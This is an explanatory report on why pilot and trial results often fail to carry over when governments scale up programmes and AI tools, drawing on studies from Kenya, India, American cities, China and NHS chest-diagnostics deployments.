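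Some benefits shrink when more people get the system. An AI tool that improves job applications might help 500 jobseekers in a pilot beat other applicants. If every jobseeker had the tool and the number of vacancies stayed the same, most of that advantage would disappear. The pilot could even exaggerate the benefit, because some participants would take jobs that people in the comparison group would otherwise have got. Economists call these market-wide changes general equilibrium effects. They could also matter for India's monsoon forecasts. A farmer who harvests more because of a forecast can sell the extra grain at the usual price, but if millions of farmers harvest more, the price may fall. Shoppers would then gain, but farmers would gain less than those in a small trial did.

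Expansion can also provoke political opposition. For example, a trade union that ignored an AI assistant in three offices might call a strike over its use in three hundred.

Scale can also improve results. A government can spread the cost of building a system over more users, and some systems become more useful as more places adopt them. For example, software firms have more reason to build products on planning data from every council in England than on data from the 20 councils that piloted Extract. Pilot results can therefore understate a system's benefits at scale, although the large studies described below mostly found worse results at scale.

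### Supporting conditions

The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright are among the best-known critics of how governments use trials. *Scaling Up What Works* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2013) summarises the criticism: a good trial can establish that "it worked here" without establishing that "it will work there".

The critics mainly argue that a cause usually needs other conditions to have its effect. AI Consult can warn a clinical officer about a dangerous prescription only if the officer types notes into an electronic record during the consultation. The warning helps the patient only if the officer acts on it and the clinic has the right drug. If any of these conditions is missing, the tool may achieve nothing. The average effect in a trial therefore depends on how many participants had all of them, and two sound trials of the same tool can produce different results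 for this reason alone.

A trial gives little direct information about those conditions. Researchers can compare groups within it, as in the reweighting example, but they can't learn how much a condition mattered if every participant shared it. All the Kenyan clinics in the trial had electronic records, so the trial could not show how much the tool depended on them. To identify such conditions, officials need a theory of change. They also need other evidence, such as interviews, observation and administrative data, to check whether each link in that theory holds in the new place.

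The same reasoning applies to the trials in the previous section. The Swedish saving in reading time would not carry over to the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram and there is no routine second reading to drop. The extra detection might still carry over. A school with long power cuts could not expect the gains of the Nigerian tutoring programme. A monsoon forecast helps only farmers who can change what they plant or when.

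Officials who choose which conditions matter can explain away any result they dislike, because a minister who opposes a tool will always find some difference between the trial sites and home. But assuming that the effect will be the same everywhere is also a claim about conditions, and often a less plausible one. Officials can limit the danger by writing down which conditions they think matter before they look at the new sites.

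### Good evidence from elsewhere or weaker evidence from home

Governments often have to choose between a rigorous trial from another country and a less rigorous comparison from their own. *Context Matters for Size* (Pritchett and Sandefur, 2013) argues that analysts give the foreign trial too much weight. For example, it criticises a 2008 proposal by Banerjee and He that the World Bank expand proven programmes around the world, including smaller school classes, which were chosen based on a study from Israel.

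Later evidence on class size was mixed. In a randomised trial in Tennessee, third-grade pupils scored about 0.27 standard deviations higher for every ten fewer children in the class. In a Kenyan trial, the same reduction raised scores by only 0.04 to 0.06 standard deviations. An Indian experiment that reduced class sizes indirectly found no significant benefit, and its estimate was slightly negative. The classes were very different to begin with. The Tennessee trial compared classes of 22 to 25 with classes of 13 to 17, while many Kenyan schools have around 60 pupils per teacher.

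Pritchett and Sandefur also argue that applying one trial's result to other countries implies a claim about bias in those countries' data. A simple comparison between users and non-users of a programme mixes its true effect with a bias, because the two groups differed beforehand. If offices with an AI tool close 20 per cent more cases than offices without it in country A, and 5 per cent more in country B, a trial in country C might find a true effect of 10 per cent. Applying that 10 per cent to all three countries implies that the offices that adopted the tool were already about 10 points better than the rest in country A and about 5 points worse in country B. That might be true, but it needs evidence. It is odd to assume that the tool's effect is identical everywhere while the bias changes direction from one country to the next.

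In *Learning from Experiments When Context Matters* (2015), the same two economists tested this on microcredit, migration and education. They measured accuracy by mean squared error, the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth, which penalises large misses heavily. For example, a comparison of local offices that overstates the effect by 3 minutes because keen offices bought the tool has a squared error of 9, while a perfect trial from a country where the true effect is 5 minutes larger has a squared error of 25. On the policies they examined, non-experimental evidence from the right place was more accurate than trial evidence from somewhere else. Further trials reduced this advantage but did not necessarily reverse it.

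The finding is a good reason to look at local data before applying a result from elsewhere, but it is less helpful for new AI systems. If nobody in the country uses a system yet, officials have no local users to compare with non-users. Even when there are local users, officials normally can't tell how biased the comparison is without a trial. The finding is also an average over a few well-studied policies, and the bias could be much larger when only the most enthusiastic offices volunteer.

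Pritchett and Sandefur do not want fewer trials. They call for "orders of magnitude more use of randomization", with organisations running trials as part of their own learning and making fewer claims about the rest of the world. Many advocates of trials agree with much of this. In *Experimentation at Scale* (2017), the economists Karthik Muralidharan and Paul Niehaus argue that researchers can answer many of the critics by running larger trials. They recommend three changes:

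- Choose the trial sites from the whole population that the policy is meant to reach, so that the sites resemble the places where it would operate.
- Deliver the programme to many people, so that the trial includes the strains of a large operation.
- Draw lots among large areas rather than individuals, so that effects on neighbours and local markets show up in the results.

The third change would help with the job-application tool. If researchers gave it to every jobseeker in 50 randomly chosen towns and compared total employment there with that in 50 other towns, jobs that passed from one local applicant to another would not raise the total. Muralidharan and Niehaus had already helped to run a trial on this scale in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. It randomised the order in which 157 subdistricts, with about 19 million people, received a new system for paying benefits.

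Large trials are expensive, and they need a government willing to choose by lottery which areas go first. They also miss any effect that reaches the treatment and comparison groups equally. If a national strike closes schools with and without a new tool, comparing the two groups will not show the harm done by the strike.

### One Kenyan programme, two deliverers

The most direct test of whether it matters who delivers a program comes from Kenyan primary schools. In 2009 the government announced that it would pay schools to hire teachers on short contracts, outside the civil service. The country was short of 61,000 teachers, and contract teachers cost much less than civil service teachers, at an average of $261 a month for the latter. Contract teachers might also work harder, because a school could choose not to renew their contracts.

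In an earlier trial in western Kenya, pupils taught by a charity's contract teachers had scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher after 19 months. Another trial, in Andhra Pradesh, had also found gains. But nobody had tested whether the Kenyan government could get the same result.

*Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial in 192 government primary schools with large classes, spread over all eight provinces. The researchers sorted similar schools into groups of three and assigned them at random. The education ministry ran the contract-teacher programme in 64 schools, the charity World Vision Kenya ran it in another 64 with the same timing and rules, and the last 64 received no contract teacher. The programme ran from June 2010 to October 2011, and the researchers tested pupils in English and mathematics before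 and after it.

| Result | Charity | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on test scores, adjusted for earlier scores (standard deviations) | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Effect without that adjustment | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Months with a contract teacher, out of 17 | 13.0 | 11.6 |
| Contract teachers present on the day of a visit | 73% | 63% |
| Contract teachers whose school received a monitoring visit | 96% | 85% |
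| Average delay in pay | 2.1 months | 3.0 months |
| Contract teachers who felt the union represented them | 15% | 38% |

The charity's programme raised scores by 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil ahead of about 57 per cent of the comparison group, while the government's programme had an effect close to zero.

This contrast depends on the adjustment for earlier scores. Without it, the two programmes differ by only 0.03 standard deviations, and neither has a statistically significant effect. The adjustment matters because the government's schools started ahead. Their pupils scored about 0.14 standard deviations above the comparison schools before the programme and 0.12 above them afterwards, which suggests that they gained nothing. The researchers checked the draw and the test data, found no serious fault, and concluded that the head start was due to chance. If so,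 the adjustment is right. Even then, the gap between the two programmes is significant only at the 10 per cent level in one version of the analysis and at the 5 per cent level in another. The trial is good evidence that the charity did better, but the result is less secure than it appears in summaries such as J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*, which reports that the government's version had no impact and doesn't mention the adjustment.

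#### Why the government's version did worse

Teacher quality does not seem to explain the gap. The government's recruits were, if anything, better educated than the charity's. Two thirds of them were friends or relatives of existing teachers or school committee members, compared with 37 per cent of the charity's, but these ties had no clear link with pupils' progress. The government and the charity also each hired a teacher in nearly nine schools out of ten.

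Late pay is a more likely cause. The government paid its teachers about three months late on average, and the charity about two. Each extra month of delay was associated with a score gain 0.06 standard deviations smaller. If the delay itself caused the weaker results, the 0.9-month difference would account for roughly a third of the gap. It may not have, since a district that pays late probably does other things badly too. The charity also monitored more schools and its teachers seem to have turned up more often, but the estimated links between these factors and test scores were too imprecise to show how much they mattered.

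The scale of the national programme provoked the union's opposition. In October 2010, four months into the trial, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. The national teachers' union sued, demanded permanent jobs for them and eventually went on strike. In September 2011 the government gave in and made all 18,000 permanent. The agreement did not cover the teachers in the trial, but those working for the government had reason to hope that it would, and if they expected permanent jobs they would have had less to fear from a short contract.

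Several findings fit this explanation. The government's teachers were 23 percentage points more likely than the charity's to feel that the union represented them, although they took no more part in the strike. Pupils whose teacher felt this way gained about 0.2 standard deviations less. Bold and colleagues note that this is about as large as the whole gap between the deliverers, but the comparison overstates the union's importance. The 23-point difference would account for only about 0.05 standard deviations (0.23 × 0.2), a little under a third of the gap.

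Bold and colleagues also compared schools within each programme. The government's programme did worse by 0.29 standard deviations where the teacher had been in contact with the union, and by 0.26 where one of the 18,000 new teachers also worked at the school. The charity's programme showed no such pattern. They therefore attribute about half of the gap to the political reaction, but this share is uncertain because both results are significant only at the 10 per cent level. It also can't simply be added to the share for late pay, because teachers waiting for their wages have more reason to turn to a union.

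#### Could the government have done better?

The trial also tested different versions of the programme. Some schools offered the teacher 67 dollars a month and others 121. Some hired and paid the teacher themselves, while in others officials or the charity's staff did. Half of the schools in the programme received training for the parents and staff on their management committee, who were supposed to check on the teacher.

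The government's best version combined higher pay, committee training and central hiring, and raised scores by 0.53 standard deviations. J-PAL suggests, plausibly, that the government needed central control to ensure consistency. But only four schools had this version, so one or two good teachers could have produced much of the result.

The national programme left out the committee training. The most similar version in the trial, with higher pay and central hiring but no training, had the worst result of any government version. That result also came from four schools and could easily be due to chance. The ministry hired the 18,000 teachers a year before the final tests, under outside political pressure, so it could not have used the results to choose a version. It expanded the programme without good evidence, even though a careful trial was under way.

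The charity, World Vision, could not realistically have done the job instead. It worked in only a small fraction of Kenya's districts, while government schools taught about 90 per cent of primary pupils. In 2005 the ministry's budget for primary education was 731 million dollars, whereas charities channelled about 4 million dollars a year of foreign aid to Kenyan primary schools.

In an earlier version of the study, *Scaling Up What Works*, Bold and colleagues also compared results across different parts of the country and found no geographic reason to doubt the earlier trials. In this case, a government that checked only whether its schools resembled those in western Kenya would have missed the problem. Reweighting by region or class size would not have revealed it either, because the effect itself changed when a ministry took over.

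The trial does not show that charities always do better. Kenya's government has successfully expanded a deworming programme for schoolchildren that also began with a charity's trial. A deworming pill works the same whoever hands it out, whereas a short contract motivates a teacher only if the teacher believes it could end. AI systems probably vary in a similar way. Software that sorts mammograms by risk changes the workflow automatically, so it may remain almost as effective when a new organisation takes over. AI Consult works only if officers choose to act on its warnings, and a new employer might find it harder to get them to do so.

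### Teaching at the Right Level in India

Another education programme in India had more encouraging results. The charity Pratham developed an approach, now known as Teaching at the Right Level, for children who have fallen behind the curriculum. Teachers test what each child can do, group children by level rather than age, and spend part of the day on basic reading and arithmetic. In an early trial in two cities, Pratham hired young women to tutor third and fourth graders who were falling behind, and test scores rose by 0.28 standard deviations.

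Pratham and a group of economists kept changing how that programme was delivered and testing each new version, whereas a government could have copied it nationwide or concluded that only a charity could run it. *From Proof of Concept to Scalable Policies* (Banerjee, Banerji and colleagues, 2016) describes the results, including the designs that failed in the regular school system.

Volunteers in Uttar Pradesh villages held reading classes outside school. Children who attended improved, but most children never attended, so the next versions used government teachers. In Bihar, these teachers ran summer camps and their pupils made progress. But when teachers received the same kind of training and materials during the school year, results did not improve.

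The summer camps showed that ordinary government teachers could use the method, so a lack of ability was not the main obstacle. During the school year, teachers were under pressure to finish the official textbook, and the timetable had no protected time for the new method. The method needed that time, and a state government had the power to provide it.

The state of Haryana set aside time each day for teaching by level and had its own school supervisors learn the method and then support the teachers. Hindi scores rose by 0.15 standard deviations. In Uttar Pradesh, Pratham held short, intensive learning camps inside government schools during school hours, which raised scores by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations.

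Only the Haryana version relied on government staff to teach. In Uttar Pradesh, Pratham's own staff led the camps with help from volunteers, so that result shows what can work inside government schools rather than what government teachers can do alone. The difference between 0.15 and 0.6 or more also suggests that who taught still mattered, although the two versions differed in other ways. Co-author Rukmini Banerji leads Pratham and so had a stake in the programme, but she and her colleagues published the failures as well as the successes.

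The two countries' experiences don't conflict. In Kenya, the government expanded its programme before it knew whether its own version worked. The Indian team used what each failure showed about delivery to design the next trial. That took more than a decade, which would be far too long for most AI tools. But an office could test changes to training, staffing or the timetable much faster if it can measure the result within weeks, as it can with the time taken to close a case.

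### Patterns across many trials

A single experiment such as Kenya's might be unusual, so researchers have compared large numbers of trials to see how much effects change when programmes move to new places or grow.

Nudges are small changes to letters, forms or reminders that encourage people to do something, such as claim a benefit. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials in academic journals with 126 trials, covering 23 million people, that two American "nudge units" ran for government. The average nudge raised the share of people who took the desired action by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials, but by only 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

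DellaVigna and Linos estimate that about 70 per cent of the gap between published trials and government trials comes from selective publication, made worse by small trials. The gap of more than 80 per cent therefore doesn't mean that nudges lose that much of their effect when governments take over. If 20 small trials test a nudge with a true effect of 2 points, and each is too small to detect anything below 6, most will find nothing significant, and many of those will never appear in a journal. The one or two that reach 6 points by luck are more likely to be published, so the published average will be far too high. Most of the remaining gap arose because the published trials and the government trials tested different kinds of nudge.

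The nudge units' average is a better guide for a government because they reported all their trials, including the disappointing ones, and most of the trials were large enough to detect small effects. Selective publication could also affect AI pilots. If ten agencies test a tool and only the two with the best results publish a case study, a reader will expect too much from the tool, even if both case studies are accurate.

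Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, examined a programme in which American energy companies sent households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. The firm Opower ran it as a randomised trial at 111 sites, covering 8.6 million households. Allcott used detailed data from the first ten sites to predict the savings at the next 101. The predictions were substantially too high, even after adjustment for households' characteristics.

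Reweighting failed here even with ten good trials, a nearly identical programme and rich data. One reason was that companies in more environmentally minded areas joined first, and their customers responded more strongly. Companies also tended to start with households that used a lot of energy and had more to save. Early sites can therefore be unrepresentative even if nobody deliberately picks favourable ones. The same could happen with an AI tool if the offices with the largest backlogs get it first.

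*How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2020) covered many kinds of development programme and found that effects varied widely between studies of the same kind. Government-run programmes had smaller effects than those run by charities or academics, even after adjusting for study size. This matches the Kenyan result, although governments and charities may also choose different places and people to help.

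Cash payments to families whose children attend school are one of the most reliable programmes in this literature. Of 29 estimates in a database that Vivalt founded, 25 show higher attendance, but they range overall from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 38. A government could be fairly confident that such payments would increase attendance without knowing whether the increase would justify the cost.

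Some of this variation is due to chance. Two trials of a programme with the same true effect will still report different results, because each samples different people. VoxDev's *Understanding the average effect of microcredit* describes an analysis which found that about 60 per cent of the observed variation in the effects of microcredit (small loans to poor households) was due to sampling. The real differences between places were moderate, and smaller than Pritchett and Sandefur or Vivalt had suggested.

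Microcredit may be unusual, and the remaining differences could still matter for a decision. But the analysis is a good reason not to read too much into rankings of pilots. If five cities test the same AI tool and report savings of 2 to 14 minutes a day, chance would probably produce part of that range even if the tool worked equally well in all five. A government that took the figures at face value might copy the top city's training course nationwide when that city had just been lucky.

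## What governments did after their pilots ended

A reliable trial result improves a public service only if officials act on it, and researchers rarely check whether they do. Of two large studies that have checked, one followed up trials in American cities and found that the cities did not act on many good results. The other traced four decades of policy experiments in China and found that the central government often expanded policies after trials in unusually favourable places.

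### Seventy-three trials in American cities

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, a nudge unit. In one trial, a city sent some people a simpler letter about their unpaid traffic fines and counted how many paid within three months. Other trials encouraged police applicants to turn up for an exam, or residents to take a free medical check-up. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the city wanted from about 15 to 17 per cent.

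Starting in March 2021, the researchers spent a year contacting every city department involved and found out what had happened after all 73 trials. They counted a nudge as adopted if the department had used at least one of the tested versions in its messages since the trial.

Cities adopted only 20 of the 73 nudges, or 27 per cent, even though the conditions for adoption were about as good as they get. The messages were cheap, and each city had tested them on its own residents. The officials who would have to adopt a nudge had helped design it, and the city had dealt with legal and political objections before the trial began.

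The strength of a trial's result made little difference to whether cities adopted a nudge. They adopted 25 per cent of the nudges that had no effect or a negative one, 25 per cent of those with a positive but statistically insignificant effect, and 30 per cent of those with a significant positive effect. Whether the city had already been sending the message before the trial mattered far more. Cities adopted 67 per cent of the nudges that changed the wording of an existing message, but only 12 per cent of those in messages created for the trial.

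The study's published figures can be combined to show both factors at once.

| Nudges adopted | Existing message | New message | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant positive effect | 9 of 10 | 1 of 23 | 10 of 33 |
| No significant positive effect | 5 of 11 | 5 of 29 | 10 of 40 |
| All trials | 14 of 21 | 6 of 52 | 20 of 73 |

The cities therefore seem to have taken evidence into account when they already had a message to improve. They adopted almost every nudge that clearly worked and about half of the others, although these groups are small. When the message was new, they dropped nearly all of the successful nudges, including two that had raised the outcome by more than 20 percentage points.

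### Inertia or cost

The cost of materials is unlikely to explain the gap between new and existing messages. A city that mails a tax letter every year has a budget for paper and postage, while a new letter needs extra money. If that were the obstacle, the gap should have been much smaller for emails, texts and other electronic messages, which cost almost nothing to send. The researchers looked at these separately and found nearly the same gap as for paper. This doesn't rule out the cost of staff time, since somebody has to compile the list of recipients and answer the replies.

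The gap was just as large between trials in the same city, which suggests that it doesn't arise simply because better-run cities both send more messages and adopt more nudges. However, only ten cities had trials of both kinds.

DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to organisational inertia, the tendency of organisations to keep their existing routines. They separate the decision to send a message at all from the decision about what it should say. An existing letter will go out next year anyway, so an official only has to paste in the better wording. With a new letter, someone has to decide to send it again, find the staff and set up a routine. If nobody does, the city goes back to sending nothing, which is what happened in every case where a city failed to adopt a new message. Many of these trials were probably stalled pilots.

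Trials were not randomly assigned to use an existing message, so other differences could have contributed to the gap. For example, existing messages were more often paper letters, and their trials more often tested simpler wording. Adjusting for these and many other features widened the gap slightly, to 60 percentage points.

The researchers also asked staff in cities that had dropped promising nudges, and 45 officials from other cities, what would help them adopt successful ones. Both groups gave their highest rating to having decision-makers treat adoption as a priority, and their lowest to stronger evidence and reminders. One official said that when managers don't expect evaluation work, "it falls off their priority list". The trials give only limited support to the officials' view, because having a department's director or chief on the team made no clear difference to adoption.

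The 118 researchers, nudge-unit staff, government workers and others who predicted the results before they were public did not foresee this pattern. Their average guess for overall adoption, 32 per cent, was close. But according to a brief on the same study by DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024), they expected adoption to rise from 11 per cent for nudges with no effect or a negative one to 47 per cent for those with a significant positive one. They also expected a gap in adoption of only 11 percentage points between existing and new messages, a fifth of the actual gap. Government workers came closer, predicting 22 points.

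If the cities had adopted every nudge with a positive result, the outcomes they were targeting would have improved by an average of 2.7 percentage points. The actual improvement was 0.9 points, a third of that. The 2.7 figure is probably too high because it uses the best-performing version from each trial, and some of those did well by luck. The adoption rate also leaves out indirect learning. For example, one department stopped sending text reminders for hearings after its trial but now sends similar texts about citations.

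### Informing mayors in Brazil

The American officials had results from their own trials, and 14 of the 15 contacts who mentioned those results years later remembered them correctly. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) tested whether political leaders would act on results from elsewhere. At a 2016 convention for newly elected and re-elected Brazilian mayors, they randomly invited 881 of 1,818 to a 45-minute session. An instructor presented trials showing that tax reminder letters increase payment, and gave the mayors a template letter.

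About 38 per cent of the invited mayors came. Surveyors phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later and found that attending had raised the use of tax reminders by about 10 percentage points, from 32 per cent. The plausible range is roughly zero to 21 points. Because most invited mayors stayed away, the invitation itself raised use by only about 4 points.

The same team ran a separate experiment on early childhood programmes, mostly with mayors. After seeing a study's result, participants on average moved their estimate of the programme's effect about 37 per cent of the way towards it. They trusted large studies more than small ones, but the difference was smaller than the sample sizes justified. They gave studies from the United States about as much weight as studies from Colombia and Jamaica.

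The Brazilian result may not conflict with the American officials' view that stronger evidence would help them least. Those officials already knew that their nudges had worked, while many of the mayors may have been hearing about the trials for the first time. A mayor can also simply tell the tax office to send letters. The experiment can't show that the evidence persuaded the mayors, since a plain recommendation from a trusted organisation might have worked as well. Hjort and colleagues also chose a cheap, simple and uncontroversial policy, so mayors might respond differently to evidence for an expensive one.

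Inertia may have mattered in Brazil too. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the session appeared to be better at getting municipalities to improve letters they already sent than at getting others to start sending them. That estimate is imprecise, and a different model fits the data about as well.

### Innovations that reached a million people

Development Innovation Ventures, a fund at the American aid agency USAID, paid for pilots, larger tests and expansion of new ideas in poorer countries. *Innovation, Experimentation, and Economics* (Kremer, 2023) reports that 22 per cent of the fund's 43 early awards went to innovations that reached more than a million people. The rate was 17 per cent for pilots and 25 per cent for larger tests, a difference that could be due to chance.

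Existing routines seem to have helped here as well. Kremer and Thomas report in *Which Development Innovations Scale?* that an innovation was more likely to reach a million users if it used an existing distribution platform, cost little per user and built on rigorous evaluations. The link with evaluation doesn't contradict the American findings, because it concerns whether an innovation had been rigorously evaluated, not how good the result was. The three factors are also hard to separate with only 41 innovations. An innovation that uses an existing platform, for instance, often costs less per user.

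The share of pilots that scale is a poor measure of whether the money was well spent when a few successes produce most of the benefit. Five of the fund's innovations produced an estimated 281 million dollars in benefits, while its whole portfolio cost 16 million, a return of at least 17 dollars for each dollar spent. One project put stickers in Kenyan minibuses urging passengers to complain about dangerous driving. The fund spent 207,000 dollars on it, a trial found that accidents fell by a quarter, and the stickers spread to more than 40,000 minibuses.

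Kremer discloses that he was the fund's scientific director and helped develop some of the innovations. The number of people reached is also a poor measure of how many benefited, because researchers often lacked a credible estimate of the effect of the version that spread. USAID (2022) nevertheless described the 99 million people reached as "lives improved".

### China's policy experiments

Since the 1980s, Chinese ministries have tested policies in selected places before deciding whether to adopt them nationally. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, used 19,812 government documents to identify 633 of these experiments between 1980 and 2020. About 54 per cent became national policy. The government rarely cancelled the others openly, and most stopped spreading.

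The researchers tested whether the sites were typical by comparing the average income of the chosen places with that of the places left out, in the year before each experiment. For experiments in cities or counties, they compared places only within the same province. If ministries had chosen sites at random, the chosen places would have been richer about half the time, but the 2021 working paper found that they were richer in 80.7 per cent of the experiments. The abstract of the journal version, Wang and Yang (2025), reports favourable selection in "most experiments".

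The most complex experiments did not have the richest sites, as they should have if the government started in rich places to give difficult policies a fair test. That can be a good reason to start there, since rich places may have more capable officials. The government also favoured rich sites more strongly when it had not already set a timetable for national roll-out, which is when it had most to learn from typical places.

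#### How the incentives work

Wang and Yang estimate that political incentives explain nearly half of the favourable selection. They work roughly as follows.

1. A ministry looks for sites, and ministers favour places they know. When a new minister had previously worked in a province, that province received about 29 per cent more of the ministry's experiments.
2. Local leaders want promotion. Those who took part in a successful experiment were 22 per cent more likely to get it, while taking part in a failed one brought no such gain. Leaders with better career prospects took part in more experiments, and they tended to govern richer places.
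3. Once chosen, local governments put in extra effort. They spent about 5 per cent more in the budget category that the experiment concerned, and ambitious leaders raised spending most.
4. The ministry sees good results and has to decide whether to expand the policy. It does not fully allow for the rich sites or the extra money.

Pilot results can mislead even when nobody falsifies them. Extra spending by the pilot sites is a particular problem, because places that had not taken part in the experiment did not raise their spending on a policy when it went national. Policies' estimated effects on local economic growth were 74 per cent smaller after national roll-out.

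A comparison between ministries supports the second step. Local leaders' career prospects affected participation almost only in experiments run by ministries that work through local governments. Other ministries control their local offices directly, so local leaders get little credit for those ministries' successes.

#### Whether the government saw through it

A government could pilot a policy in rich places and still judge it correctly if it allowed for their wealth when assessing the results. To test whether China's government did this, the researchers looked at windfalls unrelated to the policy. Chinese counties can earn large sums by converting farmland for building. How much they earn depends partly on how flat their land is and on national interest rates, neither of which affects whether, say, a new insurance scheme works. Yet if one of these windfalls doubled a county's land revenue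 during an experiment, the policy was 2.9 percentage points more likely to be adopted nationally.

Similarly, if a much more ambitious local leader took over during the experiment, the policy's chance of going national rose by about 7 percentage points. Both effects are modest compared with the overall rate of 54 per cent. They show that the government credited policies with some results that came from luck and effort, but not that luck decided most cases.

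The choice of sites can strongly affect a pilot's results. Between 2003 and 2013, more than 1,100 counties joined an experiment that put them directly under their province, rather than under a city, to give them more control over their finances. Wang and Yang found that the reform helped richer counties and harmed poorer ones, and that its average effect across the whole country would have been about zero. Because the early sites were relatively rich and the later ones poorer, the reform would have looked successful based on the first rounds alone. The experiment ended in 2015, and the reform never became national policy.

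The study does not show that China would have done better without experiments. Tighter central control isn't an obvious remedy either. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) found that a shift towards central control after 2013 led local governments to adapt policies less to their own conditions, often at an economic cost.

### Two failures with opposite remedies

The American cities mostly failed to act on good results. Governments can make adoption easier by, for instance, setting aside money and naming a responsible official before the trial starts. The Chinese government gave flattering results too much credit. Avoiding that mistake takes more caution, such as checking how typical the pilot sites were before expanding anything.

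A government that applies only one remedy can make the other problem worse. Suppose an AI tool has to save each caseworker 5 minutes a day to be worth its cost. Tool A saves 8 minutes in a pilot with hand-picked offices and extra staff, but would save only 3 in ordinary offices. Tool B saves 6 minutes in a pilot with typical offices. If the government automatically expands every tool that saves more than 5 minutes in its pilot, it benefits from tool B but wastes money on tool A. Making every expansion difficult may keep out tool A but lose tool B as well.

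### How far this applies to AI

Rewording a letter requires no new supplier, data or jobs. An AI system may need a contract, access to records, security checks and staff to review its output. Most AI pilots therefore resemble the new messages, which cities rarely kept, but face larger obstacles. DellaVigna and colleagues warn that costs and political barriers may be higher in other settings. One could reasonably expect even lower adoption for entirely new AI systems, but nobody has measured it.

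AI that fits into an existing routine may do better. Screening software, for example, works on mammograms a hospital already takes, and an assistant may be built into office software staff already use. Inertia can also keep a poor system going. If a supplier's contract renews automatically, the system stays unless someone decides to stop it.

Another difference is that the American cities settled legal and political questions before their trials, while AI pilots sometimes begin before these are settled. For example, when American federal agencies exempt a small pilot from some safeguards, the system has to meet those requirements after it has produced good results, when the pilot money may be running out.

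A government can sometimes remove procurement obstacles for many projects at once. In 2017 the Global Innovation Fund, a non-profit investor, supported a project in the Indian state of Rajasthan to expand the use of tablet software that adapts lessons to each pupil. It also paid for a short consultancy to help the state write guidelines for buying software as a service. The guidelines went to all Indian states, and several states besides Rajasthan later introduced the software, according to the fund's *Why scaling innovations is central to the development fightback*. The fund acknowledges that it can't say exactly how much the guidelines contributed.

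The Chinese experiments are closer to AI pilots in that many of them needed money, staff and new administrative arrangements. The promotion system behind them is unusual, but similar incentives exist elsewhere. A supplier that hopes for a national contract has good reason to suggest offices with tidy records and to send its best engineers, and an official who championed the pilot may not object. Wang and Yang could detect extra effort because it appeared in county budgets. In an AI pilot, much of that effort may come from the supplier's engineers or from staff who correct the data by hand, and it will not appear in the government's accounts unless someone records it at the time.

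## Field studies of AI systems in public agencies

Agency accounts leave out much of the work behind a pilot, so the best way to record that work is to observe it as it happens. Field researchers sit in on meetings, interview staff, and read contracts and risk assessments. Reporters and auditors do similar work from outside the agency, usually later. Together they have documented how AI fared in English hospitals, Amsterdam's welfare office, New York's city government and a large school system.

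### Chest X-rays in English hospitals

In mid-2023 NHS England launched the AI Diagnostic Fund. It gave regional imaging networks £21 million, or roughly £318,000 per trust, so that 66 hospital trusts, about half of those in England, could use AI on chest X-rays and CT scans. In most networks the software checked images for signs of lung cancer and moved suspicious ones up the queue. Staff had to assess each image themselves before looking at the AI result.

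Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, followed 10 of the 12 networks from March to September 2024. They did 51 interviews, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents. The table compares NHS England's plan with what happened in the three networks they studied most closely.

| | Plan | Network A | Network B | Network C |
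|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | November 2023 | March 2024 | May 2024 | September 2024 |
| First use with patients | December 2023 | September 2024 | July 2024 | January 2025 |

The plan allowed about a month between contract and first use, but these networks took two to six months to get the AI running in their first hospital. Of the 66 trusts, 24 were using it by November 2024 and 43 by June 2025, 18 months after the planned start.

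Contracting took up much of the time. Sixteen suppliers competed, and each network received between four and nine bids. Panels of clinicians, IT specialists and managers assessed the bids. They often had too much technical paperwork to go through and knew too little about AI to tell the products apart. Only two suppliers won. Some of the others disputed the decisions, and a few brought legal challenges. The networks had no authority to sign contracts for their trusts, so either one trust signed first and the others adopted its contract, or every trust signed its own. This added several weeks.

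The next problem was **local IT**. Trusts store and manage their images on different systems, so engineers often had to connect the AI separately at each trust. One network avoided this because it had already standardised its systems. Another used the programme to move its trusts to a common system, which delayed the AI but may make the next tool easier to install. An evaluator who looked only at the launch date would miss that possible benefit.

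Each trust also required its own approvals for data protection and patient safety. Many could not or would not process another trust's forms, and some committees met rarely. One trust sped up the process by having its safety officer join an extended project meeting and assess the risk documents there.

Implementation took staff time, much of it during a busy winter. Some trusts had a dedicated project manager, and interviewees thought this made an important difference. Elsewhere, clinicians and IT staff took on the role, sometimes on top of their normal jobs. In Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), the health economist Kevin Herbert says that using non-specialists delayed the launch in some places. The evaluators found that implementation costs were modest for a radiology department, but trusts had reconstructed the figures afterwards, and some were missing.

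#### Faster reports without faster diagnosis

The delays also held up the evaluation, because the researchers had planned to study the AI in use and most trusts had not switched it on. NHS England had sensibly made baseline performance data a condition of funding, but seven networks struggled to supply them. Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease*, also report that some trusts were reorganising their reporting or changing their IT at the same time. Some of these changes shortened waits before the AI was in use, which makes before-and-after comparisons unreliable.

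In the second phase of the evaluation, the AI prioritised about 90 per cent of the images that staff found highly suspicious for cancer, where the researchers could measure this. The number of patients sent for follow-up rose in some trusts and fell in others. Overall costs fell, but the estimated gain in patients' health was negligible.

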